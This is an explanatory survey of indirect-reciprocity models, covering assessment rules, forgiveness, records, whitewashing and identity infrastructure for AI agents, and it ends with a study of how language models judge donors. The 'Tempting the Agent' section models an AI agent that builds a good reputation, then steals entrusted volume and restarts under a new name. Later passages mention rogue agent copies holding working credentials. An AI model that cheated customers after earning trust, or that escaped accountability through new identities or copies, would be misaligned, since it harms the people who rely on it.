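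Under Stern Judging with b/c = 5, the tipping point is about 27% empathy by the paper's formula. Populations that start above it move towards about 73% empathy and keep cooperating, while those that start below it lose their empathy and end in defection. The two values move closer together as b/c falls, and they meet when b/c is roughly 3.4. Below that ratio, selection removes empathy from any starting point. Shunning also has a tipping point, and populations above it become fully empathetic.

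Empathy cannot persist under Simple Standing. As it settles at an intermediate level, unconditional cooperators join the discriminators, and their presence favours still less empathy. This continues until no empathy is left, and defectors can then invade a finite population. Simple Standing is more lenient than Stern Judging and needs empathy less, but it also gives agents less reason to remain empathetic.

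### Acting to please the observers

Krellner and Han, whose work includes *We both think you did wrong*, proposed changing the donor's behaviour instead. Under their approach, which they call pleasing, the donor considers how others see the recipient and acts in the way they are likely to approve of. Gita would therefore act on Eli's opinion of Finn, whereas under empathy Eli adopts Gita's opinion of him.

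If Gita knew Eli's opinions, she could help exactly the recipients he considered good. If 2% of acts were misjudged, Eli would then approve of her 98% of the time under Stern Judging, the same rate as under public assessment. Murase and Hilbe therefore group pleasing with empathy and gossip among the models that incorporate communication.

The correlation comes from that communication, so it matters whom Gita asks. If opinions are independent, Gita learns nothing about Eli's opinion of Finn by asking Dana, so she must ask the agents that will judge her. If several observers disagree about Finn, no single act can satisfy them all under Stern Judging. Under Simple Standing, helping Finn would satisfy all of them, so a donor has much less need to ask.

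### Observers who allow for error

In the remaining repair, observers account for their own mistakes. In Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay (2024), *Indirect reciprocity with Bayesian reasoning and biases*, observers know how often help fails, how often they misread an act and what share of agents are good. They use Bayes' rule, which combines prior beliefs with new evidence, to calculate the probability that a donor is good, then record the donor as good with that probability.

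Suppose help fails 1% of the time and observers misread 1% of acts. When Eli sees Gita refuse a good recipient, there are two explanations. A good donor would appear to refuse about 2% of the time, through failed help or a misreading, while a bad donor would appear to refuse 99% of the time. If 90% of agents are good, the chance that Gita is good is

(0.0198 × 0.9) / (0.0198 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 15%.

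If 99% of agents are good, there is still a 66% chance that she is good after the same refusal. Eli's reasoning is sound in both cases, but it makes him most forgiving in the populations where a defector has the most to gain. With b/c = 3, a defector that has a good reputation two thirds of the time earns about as much as a cooperator. A small share of defectors can therefore persist alongside the discriminators under Simple Standing with private opinions.

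Morsky and colleagues compared Bayesian observers with ones that take every observation at face value, across many error rates and starting populations with b/c = 3. Bayesian observers generally produced less cooperation, though only slightly less under Simple Standing and Staying when opinions were private. Under Shunning, all reputations fell to zero and nobody helped.

Image Scoring was the exception. Observers who make allowances for error can prevent the chain of refusals that normally makes this rule fail, and discriminators, unconditional cooperators and defectors can then coexist. This happens only if discriminators are common enough at the start, because otherwise they come to judge everyone bad and refuse to help. The coexistence is also fragile. At one end of the range of possible mixtures, a small fall in the number of discriminators can lead the whole population to defect.

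Biased beliefs do not reliably solve the problem. Observers who overestimate the share of good agents usually make it worse by helping defectors. Mild pessimism can help discriminators under Simple Standing when opinions are public, but strong pessimism makes them refuse to help anyone.

Under Stern Judging with private opinions, Bayesian reasoning makes no difference. Half of all opinions are still good, whatever the agent does, and defectors take over. Eli considers that Gita's help may have failed or that he may have misread her act, but not that she may have seen Finn differently. His calculation therefore leaves out the disagreement that makes Stern Judging fail, which is the one thing empathy takes into account.

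## The view that only the donor's own acts should count

Gossip, boards and empathy all try to make observers judge donors by the same opinion of the recipient. A first-order rule instead ignores the recipient and judges only what the donor did. If Dana and Eli disagree about Finn and both see Gita help him, both will judge Gita good. They will disagree about her only if one of them misreads what she did. At a 2% error rate, that happens with about 4% of acts, and the disagreement lasts only until they see her act again. Under Stern Judging, observers with the same error rate end up disagreeing about half of all agents.

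First-order rules also need less information. Under other rules, an agent's reputation depends on the reputations of the agents it met earlier, which depend on the reputations of the agents they had met, and so on. In *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records*, Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020) argue that many groups cannot trace this history without central records.

A norm that ignores the recipient also shares Image Scoring's weakness of rewarding help to a bad recipient as much as help to a good one. A donor can still be willing to treat the two differently if the donor gives up more by helping a bad recipient than a good one, as Clark and colleagues assume, or if the reward for helping exactly equals what the donor gives up, as under a rule called Generous Scoring.

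### Records that count bad acts

Clark and colleagues use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets −l and the defector gets 1 + g, so g is the gain from defecting against a cooperator and l is the loss from cooperating with a defector.

In the simplest version, an agent's record is a count of its defections, starting at 0. Noise occasionally adds 1 after the agent cooperates. When two agents meet, they see only each other's records.

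Under a strategy called GrimK, a record below K is good and any other record is bad. Two agents cooperate if both their records are good, and otherwise both defect. A bad record is permanent, but agents leave the population at random and newcomers replace them. Defecting against a partner with a bad record also adds 1 to an agent's own record, so even agents that follow the strategy perfectly move towards a bad record.

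If K, the number of recorded defections that makes a record bad, is too low, nearly all long-lived agents have bad records. If it is too high, an agent with a clean record can defect several times before anyone responds. In one example, agents have an 80% chance of surviving each round, and noise affects 2% of cooperative acts. With K = 1, only 25% of agents have good records in the long run. With K = 2, 99% do if everyone starts with a clean record, and 65% do if everyone starts with a bad one. According to *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, letting agents repair their records by cooperating does not raise the maximum level of cooperation.

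### When simple records keep cooperation stable

Let G be the share of agents with good records. If agents live long and noise is rare, two temptations limit G.

A newcomer at first earns G per round on average, since it gets 1 from each good partner. The average agent earns only G², because both records must be good. The newcomer's defections against bad partners, whom it meets with probability 1 − G, can reduce its future payoffs by at most the difference, G(1 − G). Dividing this by 1 − G gives a maximum loss of G per defection, which deters the newcomer from defecting against a good partner only if G exceeds g.

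An agent one defection away from a bad record might cooperate with a bad partner to protect its own record, though this lowers its immediate payoff by l. A good record is worth G/(1 − G), the number of good partners the agent can expect to meet before the next bad one. It defects, as the strategy prescribes, only if l exceeds G/(1 − G), or equivalently if G is below l/(1 + l).

GrimK can therefore sustain cooperation only if

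g < l/(1 + l),

and Clark and colleagues prove that a suitable K then exists. With g = 0.5 and l = 2.5, up to 71% of agents can have good records, so about half of all encounters are cooperative.

The donation game never meets this condition. When two agents each decide whether to help the other, helping costs c whatever the partner does, so g and l both equal c/(b − c). The share of good records would then have to be both above c/(b − c) and below c/b, which is impossible. With b/c = 3, for example, it would have to be above 50% and below 33%. Clark and colleagues show more generally that no record of an agent's own acts can support cooperation as a strict equilibrium, in which any deviation leaves an agent worse off, unless l is greater than g.

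Simple records can work if an agent gives up less by helping when its partner helps too. Suppose b = 3 and each agent gives up 1 when both help. By the condition above, an agent that helps a partner that refuses must then give up more than 2. This might hold for two agents working on a joint task, but it would not hold for an agent answering a one-off request, because the recipient doesn't choose whether to help.

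*Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2020) finds that records support a wider range of behaviour if they can also depend on what the partner did in the same encounter. Such records still do not require the partner's earlier reputation.

All these results assume that everyone sees the same records. Clark and colleagues expect little to change if opinions differ but partners learn each other's opinions before acting. The fully private case, which they leave to future research, could be harder. If Gita considers Finn's record good while he considers hers bad, she cooperates and loses l, and his defection adds 1 to his own record. Agents would no longer need to agree about third parties, but each would need to know what its partner thinks of it.

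### Forgiving refusals at a set rate

Generous Scoring works in the ordinary donation game and allows private opinions. Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, in *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity*, derived it from Generous Tit-for-Tat, a strategy for repeated encounters that returns help and sometimes forgives a refusal. Under Generous Scoring, an observer who sees a donor help records the donor as good. If the donor refuses, the observer still records the donor as good with probability q, and otherwise as bad. Donors help recipients they consider good and refuse those they consider bad.

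If observers misread an act with probability μ, a donor that helps gets a good name with probability (1 − μ) + μq. A donor that refuses gets one with probability μ + (1 − μ)q. Helping therefore raises the chance of a good name by (1 − 2μ)(1 − q). In a large population a good name is worth b, so the reward equals the cost when

b(1 − 2μ)(1 − q) = c, or q = 1 − c/[b(1 − 2μ)].

At a 2% error rate, observers should forgive 31% of refusals if b/c = 1.5, 65% if b/c = 3 and 79% if b/c = 5. As b grows, a good reputation becomes more valuable, so a smaller chance of losing it by refusing is enough to offset the cost of helping. The formula gives a valid probability only if b/c is at least 1/(1 − 2μ), which is also the threshold for Stern Judging under public assessment when assessment errors are the only errors.

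The table shows how different agents do in a population of followers when b = 3, c = 1 and μ = 2%.

| Agent | Gives help | Receives help | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower of Generous Scoring | 99% | 99% | 1.98 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 100% | 99% | 1.98 |
| Unconditional defector | 0% | 66% | 1.98 |

Every deviant earns the same because each act of help takes c from the donor's payoff and returns c in expected future help. Schmid and colleagues prove that no deviant can do better, however much information it uses. Generous Scoring is therefore the exception in Murase and Hilbe's proof about independent opinions. They describe it as cooperative but only a non-strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that deviants cannot gain but may do equally well.

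Private forgiveness did harm under L1 because an observer who had forgiven a defector then condemned others for refusing to help it. This doesn't happen when observers judge only the donor's own acts, since they ignore whom the donor refused.

The rule is neutrally stable at best, because the payoffs are equal only while nearly everyone follows it. If chance raises the share of defectors to 10%, the same equations give defectors 1.78 and followers 1.69. If unconditional cooperators make up 10% of the population instead, a rare defector earns 2.08 and a follower 1.98. Both types ignore reputations, so when either becomes more common, a good reputation adds less to an agent's payoff than helping takes away.

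Forgiving less provides a small safety margin. If observers forgive 60% of refusals instead of 65%, defectors earn less than followers, but unconditional cooperators earn more. The cooperators can spread until about 13% of agents ignore reputations, when the payoffs are equal again.

In simulations with b/c = 5, a population of 50 agents could find similar forgiving strategies by imitation and trial, without knowing the formula. But cooperation declined quickly once more than about one agent per generation switched to a random strategy.

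### Who has a reason to punish?

The main objection to first-order rules is that they discourage donors from punishing. Suppose Gita meets Finn, whom she considers bad, with b = 3, c = 1 and 2% errors. Refusing him saves her 1 under either Image Scoring or Stern Judging with public opinions, but it reduces her expected future help by 2.88 under the first and increases it by 2.88 under the second.

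Generous Scoring reduces the loss to exactly 1. Gita then does equally well whether or not she punishes Finn, so if looking up his reputation took any effort, she would do better not to look.

Some economists think that critics have dismissed first-order rules too quickly. Berger and Grüne (2016), in *On the stability of cooperation under indirect reciprocity with first-order information*, trace the claim that observers need more information back to research on the simplest version of Image Scoring, in which an agent is either good or bad. Berger (2011), in *Learning to cooperate via indirect reciprocity*, offers a counterexample called tolerant scoring, a first-order rule under which observers overlook isolated refusals. This tolerance lets Gita refuse someone occasionally with less harm to her reputation. But in the donation game it gives her no reason to refuse Finn rather than a good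 recipient, because observers treat both refusals alike.

### Whether people consider the recipient

Experiments suggest that people look first at what someone did, and consider whom they did it to mainly after a refusal. In *Experimental evidence of selective inattention in reputation-based cooperation* (Okada, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2018), 152 participants could uncover up to four of ten facts about a recipient before deciding whether to help. Half of the facts were about the recipient's own recent acts, and half were about the people the recipient had met. Participants looked only at the recipient's own acts in 25% of decisions, and only at the people the recipient had met in 3%. When they first saw that the recipient had helped someone, who that person was made no significant difference. When they first saw a refusal, they were more willing to excuse it if the person refused had a poor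 record.

Tateishi and Imada found the same asymmetry in ratings. Refusing a good recipient instead of a bad one lowered a donor's rating by 16 points on a scale from 0 to 100, while helping a good one instead of a bad one raised it by only 4. This comes close to Simple Standing. But when asked whom they would help, participants were more willing to help donors who had refused a good recipient than donors who had refused a bad one. Tateishi and Imada have no clear explanation for this reversal, and no money depended on the answers.

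*The Evolution of Morals under Indirect Reciprocity* (Gaudeul, Keser and Müller, 2019) reports an experiment with real payments. In groups of 12, 168 participants repeatedly chose whether to give to a new partner. From the third round, they saw the partner's last choice and the earlier choice of the person that partner had faced. Giving cost 5 or 10 units and earned the partner 25.

The table shows how often participants received help in the next round, depending on their own choice and on what their current partner had last done. The expected loss is the fall in this rate after refusing, multiplied by 25.

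| Cost of giving | Partner's last choice | Helped after giving | Helped after refusing | Expected loss from refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | gave | 86% | 47% | 9.75 |
| 5 | refused | 85% | 49% | 9.00 |
| 10 | gave | 82% | 47% | 8.75 |
| 10 | refused | 69% | 40% | 7.25 |

Participants hardly excused people for refusing someone who had refused others, and when giving cost 10, they helped these people slightly less than others. The incentives were therefore close to those of a first-order rule. The best reply was to give to everyone when giving cost 5 and to no one when it cost 10. Discriminating would have been the best reply only at a cost between 9.00 and 9.75 in one treatment and between 7.25 and 8.75 in the other. But at a cost of 5, participants still refused about half of the partners who had refused someone, although this lost them more than it saved. People may punish without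 the incentive that the theory requires, which could keep a first-order rule going longer than payoffs alone would predict.

In the last round, Gaudeul and colleagues asked the 168 participants what they would do in each possible case. Forty-eight would always give, 18 would never give, and 46 would judge only by whether the partner had given. Another 16 would refuse only partners who had refused a giver, much as Simple Standing requires, while 19 would refuse only partners who had refused a refuser. Just over a quarter of participants therefore judged by the act alone, as some language models also do. In the paper's mathematical model, every stable cooperative population is mixed, and at least some of its members consider whom their partner refused.

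## The view that identity comes first, and what infrastructure each rule needs

Every rule so far attaches a verdict to a name and assumes that the agent keeps that name. Suppose Finn refuses to help a good recipient, and everyone records him as bad. If he can return under a new name, the verdict stays with the old one. This is called whitewashing, and its effect depends on how others treat strangers.

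If other agents help newcomers as readily as agents in good standing, an agent that can rename itself freely saves the cost of helping, c, by refusing and loses nothing. Glynatsi and colleagues showed that, under public assessment, helping is worthwhile only if it gives an agent a better chance of good standing than refusing does. Free renaming guarantees good standing after either act, so helping isn't worthwhile at any benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c), whatever the assessment rule.

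### What newcomers pay when names are free

Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied this problem in the early days of online marketplaces. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, they modelled a large population in which random pairs play the prisoner's dilemma each period. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets −1 and the defector gets 2. After each period, newcomers replace a share α of the players. Everyone can see the full history of every name, and players occasionally make mistakes.

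When players can't change their names, they can cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rule in the previous period, and the average payoff approaches 1 as mistakes become rare. A player who can change names freely can defect and then escape the punishment by taking a new name.

Friedman and Resnick's solution is to make newcomers "pay their dues". Newcomers always cooperate with veterans, but in a randomly chosen share q of periods, veterans defect against newcomers. Suppose 10% of players leave each period. A veteran that breaks the rule gains 1 and, if it stays, must return as a newcomer. In a period when dues apply, that lowers its payoff by 2 if it meets a veteran and by 1 if it meets another newcomer, which it could otherwise have exploited. The expected loss is

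0.9 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1) × q = 1.71q,

so collecting dues in about 58% of periods is just enough to deter it. The average payoff is then 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 0.95.

Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population where mistakes keep occurring, no equilibrium does substantially better than one in which veterans exploit newcomers. Veterans must earn more than newcomers, or somebody would defect and start again as a newcomer. Exploitation creates that gap with the least waste, because the veteran gains half of what the newcomer loses. Starting newcomers on low-stakes dealings wastes more.

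The claim that no rule works without fixed identities is therefore too strong. Players can't trust strangers when new names are free, but most cooperation can survive if turnover is low. If 20% of players leave each period, the average payoff falls to 0.89.

The donation game suggests that honest newcomers face a similar disadvantage, although this is an inference from the model. Suppose newcomers start with a bad reputation under Simple Standing or Stern Judging, and everyone shares the same opinions. Finn then gains nothing by taking a new name. An honest newcomer earns a good reputation with its first correct act as a donor, and on average misses help once before then. That matters little to an agent that expects help a hundred times, but an agent created for a single task may never earn a good reputation.

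### When an agent abandons a good name

In Friedman and Resnick's model, the stakes are the same in every encounter. In *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026), an agent's reputation determines how much business it handles, so an agent with a better reputation has more to lose and more to steal.

An agent has a score F and a track record of depth M, each between 0 and 1. Together they determine its volume of business v, which equals √(F × M) in the baseline version. In each period, the agent chooses between two actions:

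- It can serve its customers honestly, earn a fee f per unit of volume and decide how much to spend on quality, which improves its future score.
- It can cheat, keep a share θ of the volume entrusted to it, pay a re-entry cost κ and restart with F and M both at 0.01.

Payoffs one period later count for β times as much as payoffs now. The calculation is simplest when reputations change so slowly that they are effectively fixed. Spending on quality then achieves nothing, and honest service for ever is worth fv/(1 − β). Cheating once and then serving honestly from a volume of 0.01 is worth

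θv − κ + β × f × 0.01/(1 − β).

Gatta and colleagues use θ = 0.7, f = 0.06 and κ = 0.05 as their baseline. With β = 0.9, honest service is worth 0.6v and cheating is worth 0.7v − 0.045, so cheating is worth more once the volume v exceeds about 0.45. At a volume of 0.25, honesty is worth 0.15 and cheating 0.13, while at the maximum volume of 1 they are worth 0.60 and 0.66. An agent that chooses the more valuable option therefore protects its reputation while its volume is low and gives it up once the agent is well established.

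Temptation grows with reputation in this way whenever θ exceeds f/(1 − β), that is, when an agent can steal more from one period's business than that business would ever earn in fees. For a more patient agent with β = 0.95, honesty is worth 1.2v, and cheating is never profitable at the baseline re-entry cost. Gatta and colleagues suggest that β is closer to 1 when customers arrive more often. They chose these values for illustration and did not measure them in a real market.

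A forfeitable deposit, or stake, reduces the gain from cheating. The table applies their formulas with β = 0.9 and assumes that locking up the deposit costs the agent 3% of the deposit's value per period.

| Re-entry cost | Deposit as a share of volume | When cheating pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | none | at volumes above 0.45 |
| 0.05 | 10% | never |
| 0 | none | at every volume |
| 0 | 10% | at every volume |

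The small deposit fails to deter theft when re-entry is free, because after its first theft the agent can keep stealing small amounts under new names. By the same formulas, the deposit would have to be about 21% of volume to deter the largest agents and 66% to deter an agent that has just restarted.

Gatta and colleagues also solved the model numerically for reputations that change faster. The simple threshold was less accurate there, but cheating was generally worthwhile in fewer situations if cheats had to restart under a new name than if they kept the old one with a lower score. A new name has no track record, so losing the old one is the harsher punishment. As in Friedman and Resnick's model, agents stay honest because a new name is worth little. The model covers one agent with accurate feedback and leaves out Sybil attacks, in which one owner runs many names at once.

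### The cost of making names matter

One remedy is to attach the record to somebody who cannot easily change names. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes that every AI identity have a designated human owner who is accountable for it. If a bad record followed the owner, renaming the agent would not remove it. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) calls this link to a human "thin" identity and argues that it is necessary but insufficient. Owners may be bankrupt or beyond the reach of the courts, and they have reasons to hide their connection to an agent. Even a careful owner cannot foresee or supervise every decision the agent makes.

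Technical identifiers do not by themselves link an agent to the party responsible for it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes decentralised identifiers, which need no central provider to ensure that no two agents have the same name. But this does not stop one owner from holding many names. Gatta and colleagues point out that ERC-8004, a proposed blockchain standard for agent identity and feedback, identifies an account but not the party responsible for it.

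Naming owners also takes away their privacy. Friedman and Resnick give the example of support groups for people with AIDS, which could not function without some anonymity. They propose instead a pseudonym that each person can obtain only once in a given setting. The applicant proves who she is and submits the new pseudonym in encrypted form, and the issuer signs it without being able to read it. Others can then verify the signature, but not even the issuer knows whose pseudonym it is.

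In their model, this restores full cooperation because players can safely distrust anyone without such a pseudonym. However, everyone must trust the issuer to grant only one per person, and people can still borrow other people's identities. Each pseudonym must also be limited to a defined setting. One that covers every online market makes a bad record harder to escape, but lets observers connect dealings that its owner would rather keep separate.

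Deposits and entry fees work without identifying players, but they exclude those who cannot afford them. Suppose a rich player cares about money only 1% as much as a poor one, and 10% of players leave each period. The rich player gains 1 by defecting, and re-entering costs it 0.01 times the fee, with a 90% chance that it is still there to pay. The fee must therefore be about 111 to deter the rich player, but a poor player can expect to earn only 10 during its stay.

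A deposit that honest agents get back is less of a burden, but somebody must decide when an agent forfeits it. Gatta and colleagues also find that locking up a larger deposit makes future business less profitable, so honest agents never spend more on quality in response, and may spend less.

Waiting periods are a mild form of dues. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a working service that lets agents rate tools, data sources and other agents. An unrated agent has a score of 0.5 and a confidence of zero, and Cairn recommends only agents with a confidence of at least 0.3. Confidence is n/(n + 3) for n recent full-weight ratings, so the wait ends after two such ratings.

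Cairn also halves the weight of each rating every three days, because services change and old ratings become misleading. By its formula, ten of the worst possible ratings in quick succession lower a new agent's score from 0.5 to 0.18, but after nine days without further ratings, the score is back to 0.44. An agent with a bad reputation can therefore regain almost the score of a new agent without changing its identity. In simulations by Chard and colleagues, agents that had turned bad lost most of their traffic, regained it as the evidence against them lost weight, and had to be detected again.

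### Proof in place of reputation

Cryptography might let newcomers earn trust without any history. CCTI, a British research centre announced in November 2026, gives the example of a supplier's agent that tells a manufacturer's agent about its production process, carbon footprint and finances. The records are confidential and the two have never dealt with each other, so the manufacturer cannot check these claims. A cryptographic proof could show that the records support the claims without revealing the records. CCTI hypothesizes that such proofs would let agents reach agreements that would otherwise fail.

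ARIA, a British government research agency, funds the centre. Its programme thesis, *Scaling Trust* (2026), describes this kind of cryptography as not yet practical for many applications. Secure hardware, which protects data and computations inside a special chip, is already practical for similar purposes but gives weaker guarantees. ARIA suggests using secure hardware where little is at stake and reserving cryptography for dealings that are simple or valuable enough to justify it.

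A proof about a supplier's past does not make it deliver next month. Reputation addresses that problem in the donation game. ARIA also hopes for verifiable commitments, by which an agent binds itself to a future act. These would help where a machine can check the act, but they would do less for a translation or a piece of advice, where somebody must still judge whether the agent did the job well.

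### What counts as the same agent

Records, deposits and proofs belong to a particular agent, but it can be hard to say where one agent ends and another begins. Arbel and colleagues imagine an assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection and consults agents built on other companies' models. By the time investigators arrive three months later, some of the agents no longer exist.

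In an early proposal, *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggested identifying each running instance, which is roughly one chat session. This helps investigators trace incidents, but if reputations belonged to instances, every new session would start with no reputation. They therefore also allow incident records to cover a user or a whole system. *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) raises a similar concern about permanently linking an agent's identity to a device or model instance, since either may change while the agent continues.

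Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, instead define an agent by what persists: a description of who it is, its memory, and its code, prompts and tools. The language model and the server can change. In one test, they moved an agent from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude, and it kept its identity, memory and task history, though they do not claim that it behaved the same way afterwards.

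Whether a change of model matters depends on what the reputation is for. If it is used to predict behaviour, a new model can make the old record useless. If it is used as an incentive, as in the donation game, the record still works as long as whoever controls the agent suffers when its reputation falls. *AGNT2* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), a design for a blockchain on which agents hire one another, requires reputations to survive upgrades. This protects the incentive, but it also lets an owner build a good reputation with a careful model and then switch to a cheaper one.

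Selling a name has similarly mixed effects. Friedman and Resnick cite work by the economist Steven Tadelis in which less skilled sellers buy the names of more skilled ones, so a good name is weaker evidence of its holder's skill. But an agent that can sell its name has a reason to protect its reputation even when it is about to leave.

An agent can also lose its identity without being sold or upgraded. In tests reported in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026), some agents received a persona only at the start of a conversation. By the second turn they identified themselves as the underlying model, although the conversation continued as before.

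Copying is the hardest problem. Zhao and Zhao point out that if someone copies an agent's files to a second server, both copies have the same identifier. Their system lets only one cooperating copy act for the agent at a time. It cannot stop a rogue copy that has working credentials, so outside services would have to block it.

The donation game suggests when copies could safely share one name. Suppose N copies share a name, and everyone holds the same opinion of it. If one copy refuses to help a good recipient, it saves c, and the name stays bad until one of the copies next acts as donor. On average, one copy needs help in that time and misses b. If the copies pool their payoffs, refusing leaves them worse off whenever b exceeds c. But if each copy values only its own payoff, it bears 1/N of the loss, so refusing leaves it worse off only when b/c exceeds N. With b/c = 3, at most two such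 copies could safely share a name.

Shared goals therefore matter more than shared code. Arbel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about "thick" identity, their term for dividing AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals. They propose companies that humans own and AI agents run, each with its own assets and able to act only through a secure digital certificate. A company's agents would have reason to share the certificate only with agents that had the same goals, since anyone else might waste or steal the assets. Arbel and colleagues expect companies that share it carelessly to run out of money, but until then a company's name would be only as reliable as its least loyal agent.

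### What a system must record under each rule

Once a system can identify who acted, the assessment rule determines what else it must record. In the models, observers are assumed to have this information, with no account of how it is stored. The table shows which requirements follow directly from a rule's definition and which are inferred.

| Approach | What the system must record | Basis |
|---|---|---|
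| First-order rules | Who the donor was, and whether it helped or refused | Definition |
| Second-order rules | The same, and the recipient's standing when the act took place | Definition |
| Third-order rules | The same, and the donor's standing before the act | Definition |
| Shared opinions | Gossip messages, or verdicts that an authority publishes to everyone | Inference |
| Scores or repeated judgments | Several acts by each agent | Inference |
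| Empathy | The donor's opinion of the recipient, fixed before the act | Inference |

Many logs lack even the information that the first row requires, because a refusal may leave no transaction. If a market records only completed jobs, an observer cannot distinguish an agent that refuses everyone from one that nobody has asked. In Ruan and Zhang's design, every response must name the request it answers, so an observer could in principle find the unanswered requests.

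Second-order rules also depend on when the observer looks up the recipient's reputation. Suppose Gita refuses to help Finn on Monday, when he has a bad reputation, and he regains a good one on Tuesday. An observer that checks his reputation on Wednesday will wrongly blame Gita for refusing a good recipient. The system must either store Finn's reputation with each act or keep enough history to reconstruct it. Under private assessment, Finn has no single reputation to store, so each observer needs a record of its own past opinions.

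Cairn, a working service, collects ratings of how an interaction went but has no field for the standing of the agent that asked for help. If a tool turned away an abusive client and that client rated it, the rating could look like one from a good client the tool had failed to serve. As it stands, this kind of record suits first-order rules.

Finer judgments need more observations than such a service may have. In one test, Chard and colleagues used 933 ratings of 218 tools and data sources, or about four each. On the scale from −5 to 5 studied by Schmid and colleagues, it takes six bad verdicts to turn the best score into a bad one. "Look twice, forgive once" needs only two acts per agent, but 1,000 agents each gathering their own evidence about all the others would need about two million observations. A shared log would let them reuse the same observations.

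### Who keeps the record

Agents that keep private logs reveal little about their dealings and don't need a central service. But each agent learns mainly from its own encounters, so every agent has to rediscover which services are unreliable, as Chard and colleagues point out. This resembles the population with a single observer per act, where no cooperative rule is stable against every invader.

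A central service gives everyone the same evidence, but they must trust whoever runs it. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) describes one such system as strong within a single organisation's domain but unsuited to a wider network with no party that everyone trusts. ARIA is concerned about power, because a platform through which all agents deal controls their identities, the rules and the fees, and can see everything. Pooled ratings can be unreliable even if the operator is honest. In simulations by Chard and colleagues, they became unreliable once honest raters were no longer the majority.

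Ruan and Zhang argue for a public ledger instead, because anyone could check an agent's reputation without trusting an operator or a committee. They accept that simpler arrangements can work among parties that already know one another. Their system is still a design. They aim for 300,000 to 500,000 transactions per second, but expect current limits on publishing data to hold it to 10,000 to 100,000. A public ledger may also show competitors who hires whom, unless the system hides the parties.

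A system could also keep a common log of acts and let each agent judge them. If the agents all started with the same labels and applied the same rule to the same entries, they would reach identical opinions. This would reproduce public assessment without an authority to issue verdicts, so Stern Judging could work as well as Simple Standing. Cairn already works partly this way, since replaying its log reproduces its scores exactly.

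A shared log would also limit its operator's power, because agents could recompute any published verdict and expose an operator that sold good reputations. They could not detect acts that the operator never entered, however. Agents would also still have to interpret each entry the same way. If a donor sent half an answer a day late, one agent may count that as help and another as a refusal.

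## How language models judge, and whether they agree

Agents that share a log form the same opinions only if they judge it by the same rule. Many AI agents run on large language models, which their developers did not design to follow any particular assessment rule. To find out which rules these models apply unprompted, Pires, Samson and colleagues asked 21 of them to judge the same set of donors (*How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, 2025).

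Each prompt described two people, gave the model's earlier opinion of the recipient, and stated whether the donor helped. The model had to call the donor "good" or "bad". Combining every pairing of 16 names with nine contexts and five phrasings gave 10,800 prompts for each of the four cases, or 43,200 in all. The table shows how often nine of the models answered "good".

| Model | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
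|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 100% | 0% | 100% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 0% | 96% | 14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 15% | 100% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 100% | 69% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% | 3% | 84% | 68% |
| Grok 2 | 100% | 0% | 72% | 51% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 3% | 62% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 96% | 0% | 46% | 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 2% | 27% | 83% |

The 21 models nearly agreed about donors that met a good recipient, with the one clear exception of Llama 2 7B, which approved of 85% of refusals. The models differed widely about donors that met a bad recipient. Phi-3.5 Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku came close to Image Scoring, and most of the others fell between Image Scoring and Simple Standing. Gemma 2 27B mixed Image Scoring with Shunning, and only Llama 3.3 70B came close to Stern Judging. In most model families, newer and larger versions had moved from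 Image Scoring towards Simple Standing, so their judgments depended more on the recipient's reputation.

The newest of these models dates from February 2025, and developers have since released several generations of successors.

### Cooperation under each model's rule

Pires and colleagues then simulated populations of 100 agents that all adopted one model's verdicts. Agents could help only those with good reputations, help everyone or help no one, and tended to copy those who earned more. The ratio b/c was 5, and actions and assessments each went wrong 1% of the time. When everyone shared the same opinions, agents cooperated about 96% of the time under rules near Stern Judging, 75% near Simple Standing, 51% near Image Scoring and 24% near Shunning. These are long-run averages, so they include periods when defectors were common.

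Llama 3.3 70B's rule produced more cooperation than any other model's when opinions were public, but almost none when they were private. The table uses the paper's equations to show why, for a population of discriminators that follow this rule, with b = 5 and c = 1.

| Agent | Good name, public opinions | Payoff | Good name, private opinions | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator | 98% | 3.87 | 53% | 2.11 |
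| Unconditional cooperator | 96% | 3.78 | 65% | 2.24 |
| Unconditional defector | 5% | 0.25 | 40% | 1.97 |

Discriminators earn the most when opinions are public, and they keep out both unconditional cooperators and defectors. With private opinions, disagreement damages discriminators' reputations, so unconditional cooperators can replace them and defectors can follow. By the same equations, a population of defectors would consider 46% of its members good, which makes it hard for discriminators to return.

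Only rules near Image Scoring kept a moderate level of cooperation when opinions were private. The trend towards Simple Standing therefore hurts agents unless they have a common record, in which case it helps them. Small departures from a rule also affected cooperation. GPT-4o judges encounters with bad recipients roughly as Simple Standing does, but its verdicts sustained little cooperation because it excused a fifth of refusals to help good recipients.

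### The same act in different words

A model's verdict also depended on details that are not part of any assessment rule. Changing the gender or region that the names suggested shifted the average verdict by up to almost 10%. For example, the models were more lenient towards a woman who refused a man than towards a man who refused a woman.

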